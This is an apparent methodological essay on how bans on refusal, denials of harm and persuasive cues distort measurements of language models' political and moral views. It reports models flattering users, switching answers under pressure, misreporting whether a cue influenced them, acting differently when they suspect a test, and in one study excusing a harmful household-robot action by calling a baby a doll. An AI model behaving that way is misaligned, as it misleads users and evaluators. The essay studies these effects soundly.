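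Free-text answers avoid these problems, but they are harder to compare with a forced score. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a model that gave balanced replies to all 84 political prompts in the study. It also reports estimates, from a probe of the model's internal activity, of which party's side each reply was on. Nearly all the estimates fell slightly on the Republican side, whereas forced tests usually place models on the left. *The Neutral Mask* suggests that the forced format may produce the left-wing results, because models fall back on answers that the tests happen to count as progressive. That is plausible, and the mismatch does make it harder to treat the forced results as a measure of something inside the model. But the forced results come from other studies, and a slight lean on a probe needn't mean the same thing as a position on a questionnaire.

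Earlier research disagrees on the direction of the effect. According to the overview in *GYROval* (2026), one group found that forced survey answers became close to random after correcting for the order and labels of the options, another found that cultural differences grew stronger without fixed options, and a third found models fairly consistent across both formats. These studies used different models and questions, and their formats differed in more than whether models could decline.

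Forcing models to answer may be less necessary than it was in 2024. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) put survey questions to recent models without telling them to use a particular answer format. Refusal rates still varied between models, but the models answered enough of the survey to be compared with the European public. To make the comparison fair, the researchers dropped the eight questions that at least one model had not answered.

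## Which answers are missing when a model declines

Dropping the questions that a model declines is safe only if it would have answered them much like the rest. Survey researchers face the same problem, since people who skip a question about income may earn more than those who answer it. A model may decline mostly on topics that its developer considers sensitive, and it may answer one user but decline the same question from another. An instruction not to decline can supply the missing answers, but it can also change the answers that the model would have given without it.

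### Splitting a change in score

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same items twice, first allowing it to decline and then forbidding it. Let a be the share of items on which the model volunteers an answer the first time, and S the score of those answers. In the forced round, let V be the score on the items the model had answered voluntarily and D the score on the items it had declined. The total forced score is

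F = aV + (1 − a)D.

Since aV is the same as V − (1 − a)V, subtracting S gives

F − S = (1 − a)(D − V) + (V − S).

The composition effect, (1 − a)(D − V), arises because the forced score covers extra items. It is zero if the model's forced answers to those items have the same average score as its forced answers to the others. The displacement effect, V − S, compares answers to the same items, so apart from chance it can only come from the instruction.

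In a hypothetical test of 100 political propositions, a model volunteers answers to 20, and 15 of those (75%) lean left. When it isn't allowed to decline, only 10 of its answers to the same 20 lean left, along with 50 of its answers to the other 80, so the forced total is 60%. Displacement lowered the share by 25 points, and the composition effect raised it by 0.8 × (62.5 − 50) = 10. The totals alone would show only a 15-point move to the right. If 65 of the 80 new answers had leaned left, the forced total would also have been 75%, and the ban would have seemed to change nothing.

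The same 15 points can also be split as (1 − a)(D − S) + a(V − S), which gives −10 for the new items and −5 for the old ones. This split is harder to interpret because D − S compares different items under different instructions, so it mixes the two effects.

Forbidding refusal can change individual answers even when the average answer stays the same, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Evaluators should therefore also count how many answers changed sides. Some would change even if refusal were allowed, because models answer partly at random. Running the prompts twice with refusal allowed would show how many.

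If forced answers reveal views the model already held, displacement should be close to zero on the items it answered voluntarily, because it had no withheld answers there to reveal. A large displacement is evidence that the instruction changes answers, which makes the forced answers to the declined items harder to trust too. A small displacement is weaker evidence that forced answers reveal existing views, because the instruction might leave firm opinions unchanged and still create new ones where the model had none.

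### Six assistants and a persistent user

In July 2026, Timoneda tested whether a model's missing answers depend on the topic and on who is asking. The experiment consisted of 7,500 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza.

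In most conversations, a scripted user began with seven short messages that revealed an opinion on the topic. The abortion conversations used five such users, ranging from strongly conservative through undecided to strongly liberal. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and asked twice more for a direct answer, whatever the assistant had said. Some conversations skipped the opening messages, so the assistant knew nothing about the user. The assistants could decline at any point.

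GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged each answer, first deciding whether it took a position and then scoring the position from 0 to 10. Timoneda counts every kind of declining as a refusal. A reply such as "I think both sides have real merit" counts as a position, because the assistant presents the balance as its own view. Timoneda left out the 6% of answers where the judges disagreed about whether the assistant took a position. Both judges were also among the assistants tested, so they graded their own answers, but the main results hold with either judge alone.

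The table gives the results for abortion.

| Assistant | Declined, all users | Answered strongly conservative users | Answered strongly liberal users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 76% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 16% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 9% | 31% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 14% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 35% | 5% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When given no information about the user, GPT-5.5 took a position on the first question 98% of the time without being pressed. Those positions averaged 6.8 on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. OpenAI's rule against taking a stance on moral questions evidently didn't prevent these answers.

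Claude declined 97% of the time with everyone except strongly conservative users. It treated moderately conservative users like the rest, so its willingness to answer doesn't simply rise with the user's conservatism. It may have answered the strongly conservative user more often because that user wants a ban with "no exceptions". Just before the test question, all 50 of Claude's replies to that user argued for exceptions, such as ectopic pregnancy or rape, and it may have continued to do so when asked the test question. But the strongly liberal user makes an equally absolute demand ("legal, full stop") and rarely got an answer. Timoneda describes Claude's 50 replies as accommodating the user, because a ban with exceptions scores near the restrictive end of the scale. That description is doubtful, since arguing for exceptions with someone who rejects them all is also a way of disagreeing.

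How often a model declined depended as much on the topic as on the user. DeepSeek declined 76% of the time on abortion but 35% on Catalan independence. Every assistant except Gemma almost always answered on climate change, and no assistant declined to condemn Nazism. A model's refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the list of questions.

A model can also decline a question after revealing its opinion. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the assistants' replies while the user was still explaining their views on abortion. By the user's last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 with strongly conservative users and 6.9 with strongly liberal ones. DeepSeek usually declined to answer when the user then asked the question directly.

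### Scoring a refusal as the midpoint

Evaluators who don't want gaps in their data sometimes score a refusal as 5 out of 10, reasoning that someone who reads both sides ends up near the middle position. If a model answers a fraction a of the questions from one kind of user, and those answers average m, this rule gives a score of 5 + a(m − 5). The fewer questions the model answers, the closer its score is to 5, whatever the average of its answers.

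Excluding refusals, DeepSeek's answers on abortion averaged 0.1 with strongly conservative users and 8.2 with strongly liberal ones. With refusals scored as 5, the averages become 4.2 and 5.8, and DeepSeek looks moderate, with a slight lean towards each user's politics. But probably no conservative user received an answer that would score 4.2, because about five in six of the replies to them declined to take a side and the rest supported an almost total ban.

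Scoring refusals at the midpoint can also create a pattern. Gemma stated the scientific consensus on climate change to nearly everyone but declined to answer sceptics 42% to 48% of the time. The answers it did give to strongly sceptical users averaged 9.5 out of 10, on a scale where 5 means treating acceptance and scepticism of the science as equally credible. Scoring its refusals as 5 more than triples the apparent effect of the user's views on its answers, from 0.20 to 0.69 points for each step from one type of user to the next.

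Scoring refusals as 5 can also hide changes between versions of a model. Timoneda had put the same abortion script to the older Grok 3 in February 2026. Grok 3 answered moderately conservative users 13% of the time, and Grok 4.3 answered them 33% of the time. The average answer to strongly liberal users fell from 9.2 to 4.4. Yet with refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, which would suggest that little had changed. The February conversations weren't part of the planned experiment, and GPT-5.5 was the only judge for this comparison.

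A score of 5 is only approximate, even as a measure of what users read. In a pilot study with an earlier GPT model, Timoneda scored replies by hand, including 555 that the two judges later excluded, nearly all as refusals. Timoneda gave 347 of these a 5, 203 a 6 and five a 7. More than a third of the replies that took no position by the judges' standard still seemed to a human reader to lean slightly towards legal abortion.

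### Putting limits on the missing answers

A researcher can calculate how much the missing answers could change the result instead of guessing a value for each one. The most cautious method is to fill them in with the most extreme values. Assuming that every missing answer to a liberal would have been 0 and every missing answer to a conservative 10 gives the smallest possible gap between DeepSeek's two groups of users. The reverse assumption gives the largest. For DeepSeek on abortion, the range is from −6.3 to 9.5, so the gap could be large in either direction. GPT-5.5 declined so rarely that its whole range, 1.5 to 4.9, is above zero. It therefore gave liberals more permissive answers than conservatives, whatever its missing answers would have been.

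Lee bounds are narrower because they rest on an extra assumption. The economist David Lee published them in 2009 for studies of job training, where wages are missing for people without a job. Timoneda assumes that changing the user from one type to the other can add answers or remove them, but not do both. DeepSeek answered about 16 in 100 questions from strongly conservative users and 26 in 100 from strongly liberal ones. On this assumption, it would have answered the 16 for either user, and 10 of the 26 have no conservative counterpart. Because nobody knows which 10, the researcher calculates the gap twice, once without the 10 most permissive answers to liberals and once without the 10 least permissive. The true gap, for questions that DeepSeek would answer for either user, lies between the two results, 7.8 and 8.4 points.

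For Claude, the method removes 86% of the answers to strongly conservative users and gives bounds of −0.4 to 4.6. The experiment shows that Claude answered these users more often, but because the range includes zero, it does not show that Claude told them anything different.

The bounds assume that changing the user or the prompt either only adds answers or only removes them, which could be false. If DeepSeek answers conservatives for one reason and liberals for another, changing the user's politics would add answers in some conversations and remove them in others. The assumption seems safer when comparing free answers with forced ones, since a ban on declining should rarely make a model decline more. But pressing a model for an answer can also make it answer less often. Grok 4.3 answered 34% of strongly liberal users at first, 24% after one request for a direct answer, and 30% after two.

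The same reasoning applies to a study that publishes only its totals. In the invented example, suppose a reader knows that the model volunteered 20 answers, 75% of them left-leaning, and that 60 of its 100 forced answers leaned left. Anywhere from none to all of the forced answers to those 20 items could have leaned left, so displacement could be anywhere from −75 to +25 points. If the model had instead volunteered 80 answers, again 75% left-leaning, between 40 and 60 of the forced answers to those items would have leaned left, and displacement would be between −25 and 0 points. If the study published its answers item by item, readers could calculate displacement exactly.

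### What asking again changed

The two follow-up requests in Timoneda's experiment are much milder than a ban on refusal. In the abortion script, the user says "I'm not looking for a debate, I just want to know" and then asks for a direct answer without different points of view. On some topics, these requests were enough to stop most of the declining. DeepSeek took a position on Catalan independence in 19% of its first replies, 95% of its second and 97% of its third. Mistral went from 1% to 13% and then 61%, and Grok from 9% to 32% and then 50%.

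DeepSeek gave most of its positions on independence only after being pressed, and they varied with the user's views. On a scale where 10 is full support for independence, they averaged 1.7 with strongly unionist users and 9.8 with strongly pro-independence ones. Missing answers can't explain a gap this large, even on the most cautious assumptions. The pressed answers don't look like a settled opinion that DeepSeek had withheld. For this question, the forced score on declined items, D, would have no single value because it would depend on who was asking.

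Pressing the model for an answer also worked better for some users than for others. After the second request, Grok 3 stated a position on abortion to 68% of moderately liberal users, but to only 4% of strongly conservative users and none of the undecided ones. Repeating a question until the model answers can therefore replace one unrepresentative set of answers with another.

Published averages can't always separate new answers from changed ones. Grok's average position with strongly unionist users was 2.8 across five first replies and 1.2 across 45 third replies. If the same five conversations produced answers both times and those answers stayed at 2.8, the other 40 averaged about 1.0 and the whole change comes from new answers. If third replies averaged 1.2 whether or not Grok had answered at first, the whole change comes from Grok changing its answers. The full transcripts, which Timoneda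 plans to release, would show how much each contributed.

GPT-5.5 never declined to say whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so missing answers can't explain why its answers changed. Its first replies to users who hated the idea averaged 3.4, on the "no" side of the scale. By the third reply, after two polite requests, including one for a "yes or no", the average across all users was 9.8, which is possible only if the average for the pineapple haters was at least 9. Nearly all the third replies were five words or fewer, so some of the increase comes from mild approval being shortened to a bare "Yes". But that can't explain why the average for the pineapple haters moved from the "no" side of the scale to the "yes" side.

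A defender of hidden values could welcome this result. When GPT-5.5 knew nothing about the user, its first answers averaged 7.1, so it leaned towards pineapple anyway, and pressing may have stripped away some flattery. Grok on climate change fits the same reading. It never declined, and with the type of user held constant, each request moved its answers about 0.85 points towards the scientific consensus, which was also its position with users it knew nothing about. (The judges disagreed about how to classify 16% of these answers, which are left out.)

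On gun control, by contrast, Grok agreed with users more when pressed. At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns, a subject that hadn't come up before, and again pressed twice. Grok gave a bare "Yes" in 35% of its answers to strongly anti-abortion users, nearly always after pressing, and never to users who favoured abortion rights. A request for a straight answer can therefore make a model agree with the user less on one topic and more on another, so the direction has to be measured each time.

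### Modelling the decision to answer

Wachter and colleagues included declining as a response in their statistics instead of correcting for it afterwards. They wrote 105 statements about economic and social issues in the United States and collected 105 free-text replies to each from six models. These were ChatGPT 3.5, a small Llama model, and four copies of these two that the researchers had trained further to sound liberal or conservative. A Mistral model sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

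Their analysis has two stages. The first estimates how likely a model is to decline each statement:

P(decline on item i) = exp(α_i(θ − β_i)) / (1 + exp(α_i(θ − β_i))).

(The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which wouldn't give a probability.) Here θ is the model's general tendency to decline, β_i is the level of θ at which it declines statement i half the time, and α_i is how sharply statement i separates models that decline from models that don't. If α_i is 1, a model one unit above β_i declines about 73% of the time. The second stage excludes the declined replies and uses a related formula to place each model on a left-right scale.

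ChatGPT 3.5 declined 92.55% of the time and Llama 55.02%. In the second stage, each model's results fell between those of its liberal and conservative copies. Wachter and colleagues conclude that standard models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed.

The high rate of declining is good evidence that ChatGPT 3.5 seldom expressed political opinions when it didn't have to. The evidence about which way it leaned is much weaker, because it took a position in only about 820 of its 11,025 replies. The four partisan models supplied about 88% of all the answers in the second stage, so they largely determined what the left-right scale means. A model can also easily pass the test of falling between two models trained for opposite sides.

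Having two stages does not solve the problem of unrepresentative answers either. The second-stage formula can compare models that answered different statements, much as an exam board can compare students who were assigned different papers. But the comparison is unfair if students choose their own questions according to how they expect to do. If ChatGPT 3.5 held back its left-leaning answers more often than its right-leaning ones, the second stage would make it look more balanced than it would if it were forced to answer.

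Training one copy of ChatGPT on liberal text and another on conservative text cut the rate of declining to 0.42% and 1.66%, respectively. The two copies then gave opposite opinions, so getting a model to stop declining doesn't by itself show what the original would have said if it had answered.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) contains a neater way to separate how often a model chooses from which action it chooses, though the researchers didn't fully use it. They define the likelihood of an action as the total probability of every reply that means the model would choose it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the likelihoods of two actions, such as agreeing or refusing to help a dying parent end their life. Some replies choose neither, so p₁ + p₂ can be less than one. The sum is how often the model chooses either action, and p₁/(p₁ + p₂) is how often it chooses the first action when it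 makes a choice.

The researchers told the 28 models not to begin with phrases like "As an AI language model" and sampled ten replies to each version of the 680 ambiguous dilemmas. They discarded invalid replies and calculated the likelihoods from the rest. If a model gave no valid reply to a scenario in a particular format, they recorded 0.5. A model that refuses nine times and picks the first action once therefore gets the same likelihood as one that picks it all ten times, and a model that always refuses gets the same score as one that picks each action half the time. This distorted the results little in 2023, because only around 1% of most models' replies were invalid. It would distort them a lot for a model that declines as often as Claude did on abortion.

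The study separates two kinds of indecision in the answers that remain. The researchers asked about each dilemma in six ways, using three formats and both orders of the options. A model may give mixed answers to each version, which suggests that it is torn. Or it may answer each version firmly but contradict itself between versions, such as by always picking "A". Either pattern can produce a 50–50 split overall. Most of the 28 models were unsure about the ambiguous dilemmas, but GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had clear preferences and mostly agreed with each other. For example, all four would refuse to help the dying parent. The researchers suspect that safety training gave these models their preferences.

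### Refusals that single someone out

Sometimes the missing answers all concern one person. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Claude 3 Haiku would estimate Donald Trump's popularity but not Kamala Harris's. The researchers warn that the remaining models may be the ones most willing to give confident numbers, which would make their results unrepresentative of models in general.

The missing estimate doesn't seem to change the main result in this case. All nine remaining model set-ups overestimated the share of people with a favourable opinion of Harris. Their median estimate was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls. Even if the tenth estimate had been low, nine out of ten would still have been too high. But without it, we can't tell whether Claude 3 Haiku treated the two candidates alike. And since the models were predicting other people's opinions, the refusal isn't evidence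 of which candidate Claude 3 Haiku favoured.

Refusal rates can also depend on the language of the question. Timoneda cites an audit by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but 19% of those asked in English. An evaluator who tested only in English would have seen the chatbot answer most of these questions and missed that it rarely answered them in Russian.

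Gemma treated vaccine sceptics much as it had treated climate sceptics. Asked whether vaccines are safe and effective, it declined 47% of the time with users who strongly doubted it and at most 5% of the time with everyone else. It clearly endorsed vaccines to users it knew nothing about. Gemma may have been avoiding an argument with the sceptics, but GPT-5.5 and Claude answered them every time and stood by the evidence. A questionnaire with no information about the user would have recorded Gemma as firmly in favour of vaccines and never declining, and would have missed how often it declined to answer strong sceptics.

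## Whether the wording of the instruction pushes the answer

The wording of an instruction not to decline may favour one answer. Suppose a dilemma describes an AI system that runs a warehouse. A manager orders it to switch off a smoke alarm that keeps sounding, so that an urgent shipment can leave on time. The evaluator asks the model whether the system should switch the alarm off or leave it on. Switching it off is the harmful option because people work in the building.

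If the model declines to choose, the evaluator might add any of four things to the prompt. An assurance that nobody is harmed changes the facts the choice depends on. A threat, such as the user losing their job, adds another consideration. Calling the question an experiment reveals that it is a test, which may change how the model behaves. A bare order to pick an option puts obedience ahead of judgement, even though the dilemma is itself about whether to obey.

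The bare order may still influence the answer, even though it seems the most neutral because it doesn't name an option. Leaving the alarm on means refusing the manager, and a model that has just read "you may not refuse" might apply that rule to the manager's order too. In a trolley dilemma, doing nothing could similarly look like declining. An evaluator can check for this confusion by including dilemmas in which the harmful option is the one that resembles a refusal.

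### Telling the model that nobody is harmed

Suppose the model recommends switching the alarm off whenever

B − wH > 0,

where B is the benefit of shipping on time, H is the expected harm to the staff, and w is how much the model cares about harm. Let B be 2 and H be 5. A careful model with w = 1 gets −3 and leaves the alarm on. If the prompt then adds that nobody is harmed, H becomes 0, the total becomes 2, and the model switches the alarm off. Its values, represented by w, are the same as before. Someone who would never push a stranger off a bridge may happily push a stunt performer onto an airbag, and nobody would call that inconsistent.

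A model that doesn't care about harm at all (w = 0) switches the alarm off in both versions. The careful model gives the same answer in the version with the denial of harm, so an evaluator who asked only that version couldn't tell the two models apart. Asking both versions would help a great deal. A model that changes its answer was probably responding to the harm, which counts in its favour. A model that picks the harmful option both times is more worrying.

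If the model leaves the alarm on both times, it may not believe the assurance. If it gives the assurance a probability p of being true, the expected harm is (1 − p)H, and the careful model in this example switches the alarm off only if p is above 0.6. So a cautious answer after a denial of harm could come from strong values or from doubt about the denial.

The assurance "No one is actually harmed", from the study of self-driving cars, is also ambiguous. It could mean that the people in the story come to no harm, or that the story is fiction and the answer affects nobody real. If it means that the story is fiction, the warehouse staff are still in danger within the story, so a model asked what the system should do has no reason to change its answer. A model that does change its answer may have misread the sentence, or may have been treating its answer as an action with real effects. The change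 is arguably inconsistent only on this reading. If the assurance means that the people in the story are unharmed, a dilemma in which both options kill somebody is no longer a dilemma, and the model's choice is weak evidence of how it values lives.

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, had the opposite problem. They put models in charge of a simulated household robot and gave them harmless-sounding orders in dangerous scenes, such as closing a microwave with a cat in the way of the door. Without a reminder that the scene was real, the models often called a baby a doll before acting. The researchers therefore ended their standing instructions with "This is a real home and everything in the images is real". The models may have believed the baby was a doll or used that as an excuse, but either way, they justified the action partly by whether the victim was real.

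Describing consequences seems to have a moderate effect on models' decisions in ordinary dilemmas. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared models' decisions with and without a description of each choice's consequences, and the same model made the same decision in both cases 73% to 97% of the time. Some of the changes would probably have occurred if the researchers had just repeated the question. Describing a consequence also changes a prompt less than denying one does, because a model can often guess the consequences from the dilemma itself.

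### Stakes, and the suspicion of a test

A threat such as "choose, or I will lose my job" gives the model a reason not to decline. Any choice avoids the threatened harm, so in principle the threat should make the model answer without affecting which answer it gives. The Political Compass experiments that used such threats don't show whether this holds in practice, because they counted valid answers and not how often models switched sides.

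There is better evidence for stakes that depend on the choice itself. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) had nine models choose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise none. A model's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount at which it is indifferent between the two. A model that maximizes the average payoff has a certainty equivalent of 10, and a lower figure means more caution. The study then added a short explanation of what the tokens would provide, such as extra computing power for an AI system, or money for a person at ten dollars a token.

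A sentence about consequences changed the answers of every model except GPT-5.6, eight of the nine tested. Twenty of the 42 usable comparisons showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards caution. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, settled for 0.67 fewer tokens when they represented money for a person. The researchers leave open whether any of the models thought the payoffs were real.

Other scenarios were more realistic, including ones about a pension fund and a new crop variety. Most models still chose by average payoff, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the 13 scenarios. The realistic versions also introduced new subjects, with legal duties and long-term effects that a game with tokens doesn't have, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calling a dilemma hypothetical. When Opus 5 chose the safer pension fund, it cited the duty to protect teachers' retirement savings.

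The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two results from the same year. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being in a test into the reasoning of openly available models and found only a limited effect on their benchmark answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a third experiment, by Schoen and colleagues, in which adding or removing reasoning about being in a test changed how often a model acted covertly.

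A test can also influence a model that never mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that models scored as safer after further training on invented documents about how evaluations work, even though they never remarked on being tested. An evaluator also cannot infer the effect on a model's answers from how well it spots tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues in which recognizing a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

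These experiments mostly concern safety tests, and models may respond differently to moral dilemmas. If the same tendency applies, a model that suspects a test should be more likely to leave the smoke alarm on, while telling it that nobody is harmed should make it more likely to switch the alarm off. The sentence "This is only an experiment and nobody is harmed" could have both effects. If they cancelled out, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the sentence had no effect.

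### When instructions change moral verdicts

Instructions about how to answer can change a verdict even if they add no facts or stakes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models had to decide whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one. The researchers then altered either the story or the instructions and counted how many verdicts changed.

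| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs of the same prompt) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence of the story | 7.5% |
| An added hint about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model explains first and gives its verdict second | 22.8% |
| The same instructions move to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No labels or instructions, so the model gives free advice | 55.0% |

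Changes to the story altered 12.4% of verdicts on average, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the way of asking matters most. But the percentages for stories and instructions aren't fully comparable. The story percentages come from the whole collection, in which more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, by far the most stable verdict. The instruction percentages come from 100 stories that the researchers chose to give equal numbers of all four verdicts, so this sample includes more borderline cases. If both kinds of change were tested on the same stories, retelling a story from another point of view might well matter more than moving the instructions or asking for the explanation first.

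The comparison with free advice is the most relevant to forced answers, and its effect is much larger. When the prompt did not demand a verdict, models gave none in 21% of cases, and the share of verdicts that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Even if all the missing verdicts would have blamed the narrator, they would explain only 21 of the 29 points. At least eight points must come from models that took a different position, which is a displacement effect.

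Some caution is necessary because another model sorted the free advice into verdicts, and two human readers agreed on only 66% of a sample, though they agreed on 89% when they only had to say whether the narrator was at fault. Random sorting errors should also go in both directions, but across all the altered instructions, changes that cleared the narrator outnumbered those that blamed the narrator by more than four to one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the structured prompt brings out a "moral judge" that isn't the models' default behaviour. That fits the idea that an instruction can work like a persona, although removing the labels also changed the task from judging to advising.

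Instructions can also influence a choice by naming what to consider. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, all 12 models chose a compromise or a reframed option more often when the prompt emphasized resolving the conflict than when it was neutral. The label on an option also affects how often models take it, so a finding that a model "prefers not to choose" depends partly on the evaluator's wording. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models that had to allocate care between patients were given a third option, which they took in 79.3% of trials when it was labeled "decide randomly" and in 59.1% when it was labeled "decline to choose".

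### Honest and flattering instructions

Okada and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing the instruction and keeping the questionnaire the same. Nine models answered as 50 invented characters, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to make a really good impression. For each trait, the researchers divided the average shift between the two conditions by the standard deviation of the shifts across characters, so a large value means the instruction moved nearly every character in a similar way.

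On ordinary rating scales, all nine models shifted towards the socially approved end of all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With pairs of statements matched for desirability, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. The matched questionnaire had 30 answers per character instead of 60, which makes its scores noisier. This could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, because the drop is so large.

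How much an instruction steers a model can depend on which answers are available. A request to look good could change the answers far more in the smoke-alarm dilemma, where leaving the alarm on sounds much more responsible. Every version of the experiment included one of the two instructions, so it can't show whether asking for honesty also changed the answers.

### Pushing in both directions

Testing a cue in only one direction can't show whether a model is easier to push one way than the other. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) therefore asked each question three times: without a cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with the same cue favouring option B. In one test, five models chose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. A typical cue was "I personally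 would prefer to save", followed by one of the groups.

The cues shifted the share choosing an option by an average of 15.0 percentage points on these questions, 17.7 on ambiguous stories about age and social class, and 12.3 on everyday dilemmas. Repeating the original questions without a cue moved the shares by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek chose one answer 47% of the time without a cue. Adding a cue about which people "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on the direction of the cue.

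An instruction that forbids refusal doesn't usually name an answer, so it probably affects the choice less than one that does. But the audit's results are a reason to distrust an even split. On the questions about saving lives, in 44% of the conditions where a model had seemed neutral, it was easier to push in one direction than in the other. If a ban on declining contains even a slight hint of what the evaluator wants, it could push such a model toward one answer.

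The direction of the effect is hard to predict from the wording. Of the significant effects, 17.7% on the life-saving questions and 10.5% on the ambiguous stories went against the cue. When GPT-5.2's reasoning was turned off, about three-quarters of its significant effects went against the cue on both sets. The researchers asked models afterwards whether there had been any attempt to influence them. In 78% of the cases where a cue had backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but said it had made no difference, so evaluators can't rely on a model's own account of whether an instruction affected its answer.

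Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, also pushed models towards both right and wrong answers, by claiming that experts or most people favoured a given answer. They tested nine models, from small Llama models to GPT-4o, on factual and moral questions with two options. On factual questions, models on average corrected 40.2% of wrong answers after a helpful claim and abandoned 31.8% of correct answers after a misleading one. On moral questions, the averages were 36.8% and 37.1%.

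Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish helpful pressure from misleading pressure on moral questions. Their data don't really support this, because before any pressure, the models' answers matched the benchmark's only 50.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If the "correct" answers are unrelated to a model's own, then helpful and misleading claims both just tell the model that it should have picked the other option. Even a model with excellent judgement would then switch equally often in response to each. The data do show that models switched on more than a third of moral questions when the prompt said that experts or most people preferred the other option. The rate ranged from about one in nine for the largest Llama model to about two in three for the smaller version of GPT-4o.

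How far a prompt shifts a model's answer also depends on whose view the prompt cites. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with a seven-point answer scale. They then repeated each dilemma, attributing a position the model hadn't favoured to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o rated that position as more probable than its original choice in 91% of trials when it was attributed to GPT-4o's own earlier answer, 44% when it was attributed to the user, and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The five newer models also gave more weight to positions attributed to themselves than to those attributed to another AI, but the gap was only 5 to 27 points.

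When an evaluator gives a questionnaire in one long conversation, a ban on declining may lead the model to answer the first question arbitrarily. That answer stays in the conversation as the model's own, and a model like GPT-4o might keep its later answers consistent with it. The model's views would then look more coherent than they are.

### A two-by-two experiment

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of a ban on refusing, or of a denial of harm, on a model's value choices. The closest study, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026), tested hazardous factual questions rather than values. It found that demanding a single-letter answer cut one small model's tendency to refuse these questions about tenfold.

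Testing both instructions would take four versions of each dilemma, one with neither instruction, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. The table gives invented results for the share of replies in which the model chooses the harmful option, such as switching the alarm off.

| | No denial of harm | Denial of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **No ban on refusing** | 10% | 40% |
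| **Ban on refusing** | 15% | 60% |

On its own, the ban adds 5 points and the denial adds 30. If the effects simply added up, the version with both would reach 45%. It reaches 60%, so the interaction is

60 − 40 − 15 + 10 = 15 points.

In these figures, most of the 50-point rise between the first and last versions comes from the denial, which changed the facts. An evaluator who compared only those two versions might attribute the whole rise to the ban and conclude that it had "revealed" a willingness to do harm.

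Part of the interaction depends on the choice of scale, because the same effect adds fewer percentage points to a share that starts near zero. The ban multiplies the odds of a harmful choice by 1.59, and the denial multiplies them by 6. Multiplying the odds by both factors gives an expected share of 51%. The observed share is nine points higher, and that gap is a better sign that the two instructions reinforce each other.

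Wang and Koch have already used this design on a smaller question. To find out why "Note that your previous answer was X" was so persuasive, they tested "Note that" and "your" separately on 20 dilemmas. GPT-4o adopted the planted position in 10.8% of trials with neither phrase, 13.3% with "Note that", 24.2% with "your", and 80.6% with both. The combined effect was 54 points larger than the sum of the separate effects. Testing either phrase alone would have badly underestimated the effect of the full sentence, and the same could be true of instructions that forbid refusal and deny harm together.

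The experiment would also have to record how often the model declines. Suppose that with neither instruction, it declines 40% of the time, chooses the harmful option 10% of the time and chooses the safe one 50% of the time. The harmful option then makes up 10 of every 60 replies that take a position, or about 17%. If the ban stops all the declining and the harmful option rises to 15% of all replies, the 5-point increase came from the model answering more often, with no sign that the ban pushed it towards harm overall.

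A few additions would make the results easier to interpret. Versions without an instruction could include an irrelevant sentence of the same length, to control for any effect of extra text alone. The denial of harm should come in two forms, one saying that the people in the story are safe and the other that the story is fiction. Questions with no victim, such as the tax proposition, would serve as a check, because a denial of harm gives a model no good reason to change its answer about taxation.

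### How large an effect has to be

With 1,000 replies to each of the four versions, the invented interaction of 15 points would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it would be convincing. But the standard error covers only the variation between replies to the same wording. Another way of writing "you may not refuse" might give a different result, and collecting more replies to the original wording wouldn't reveal that.

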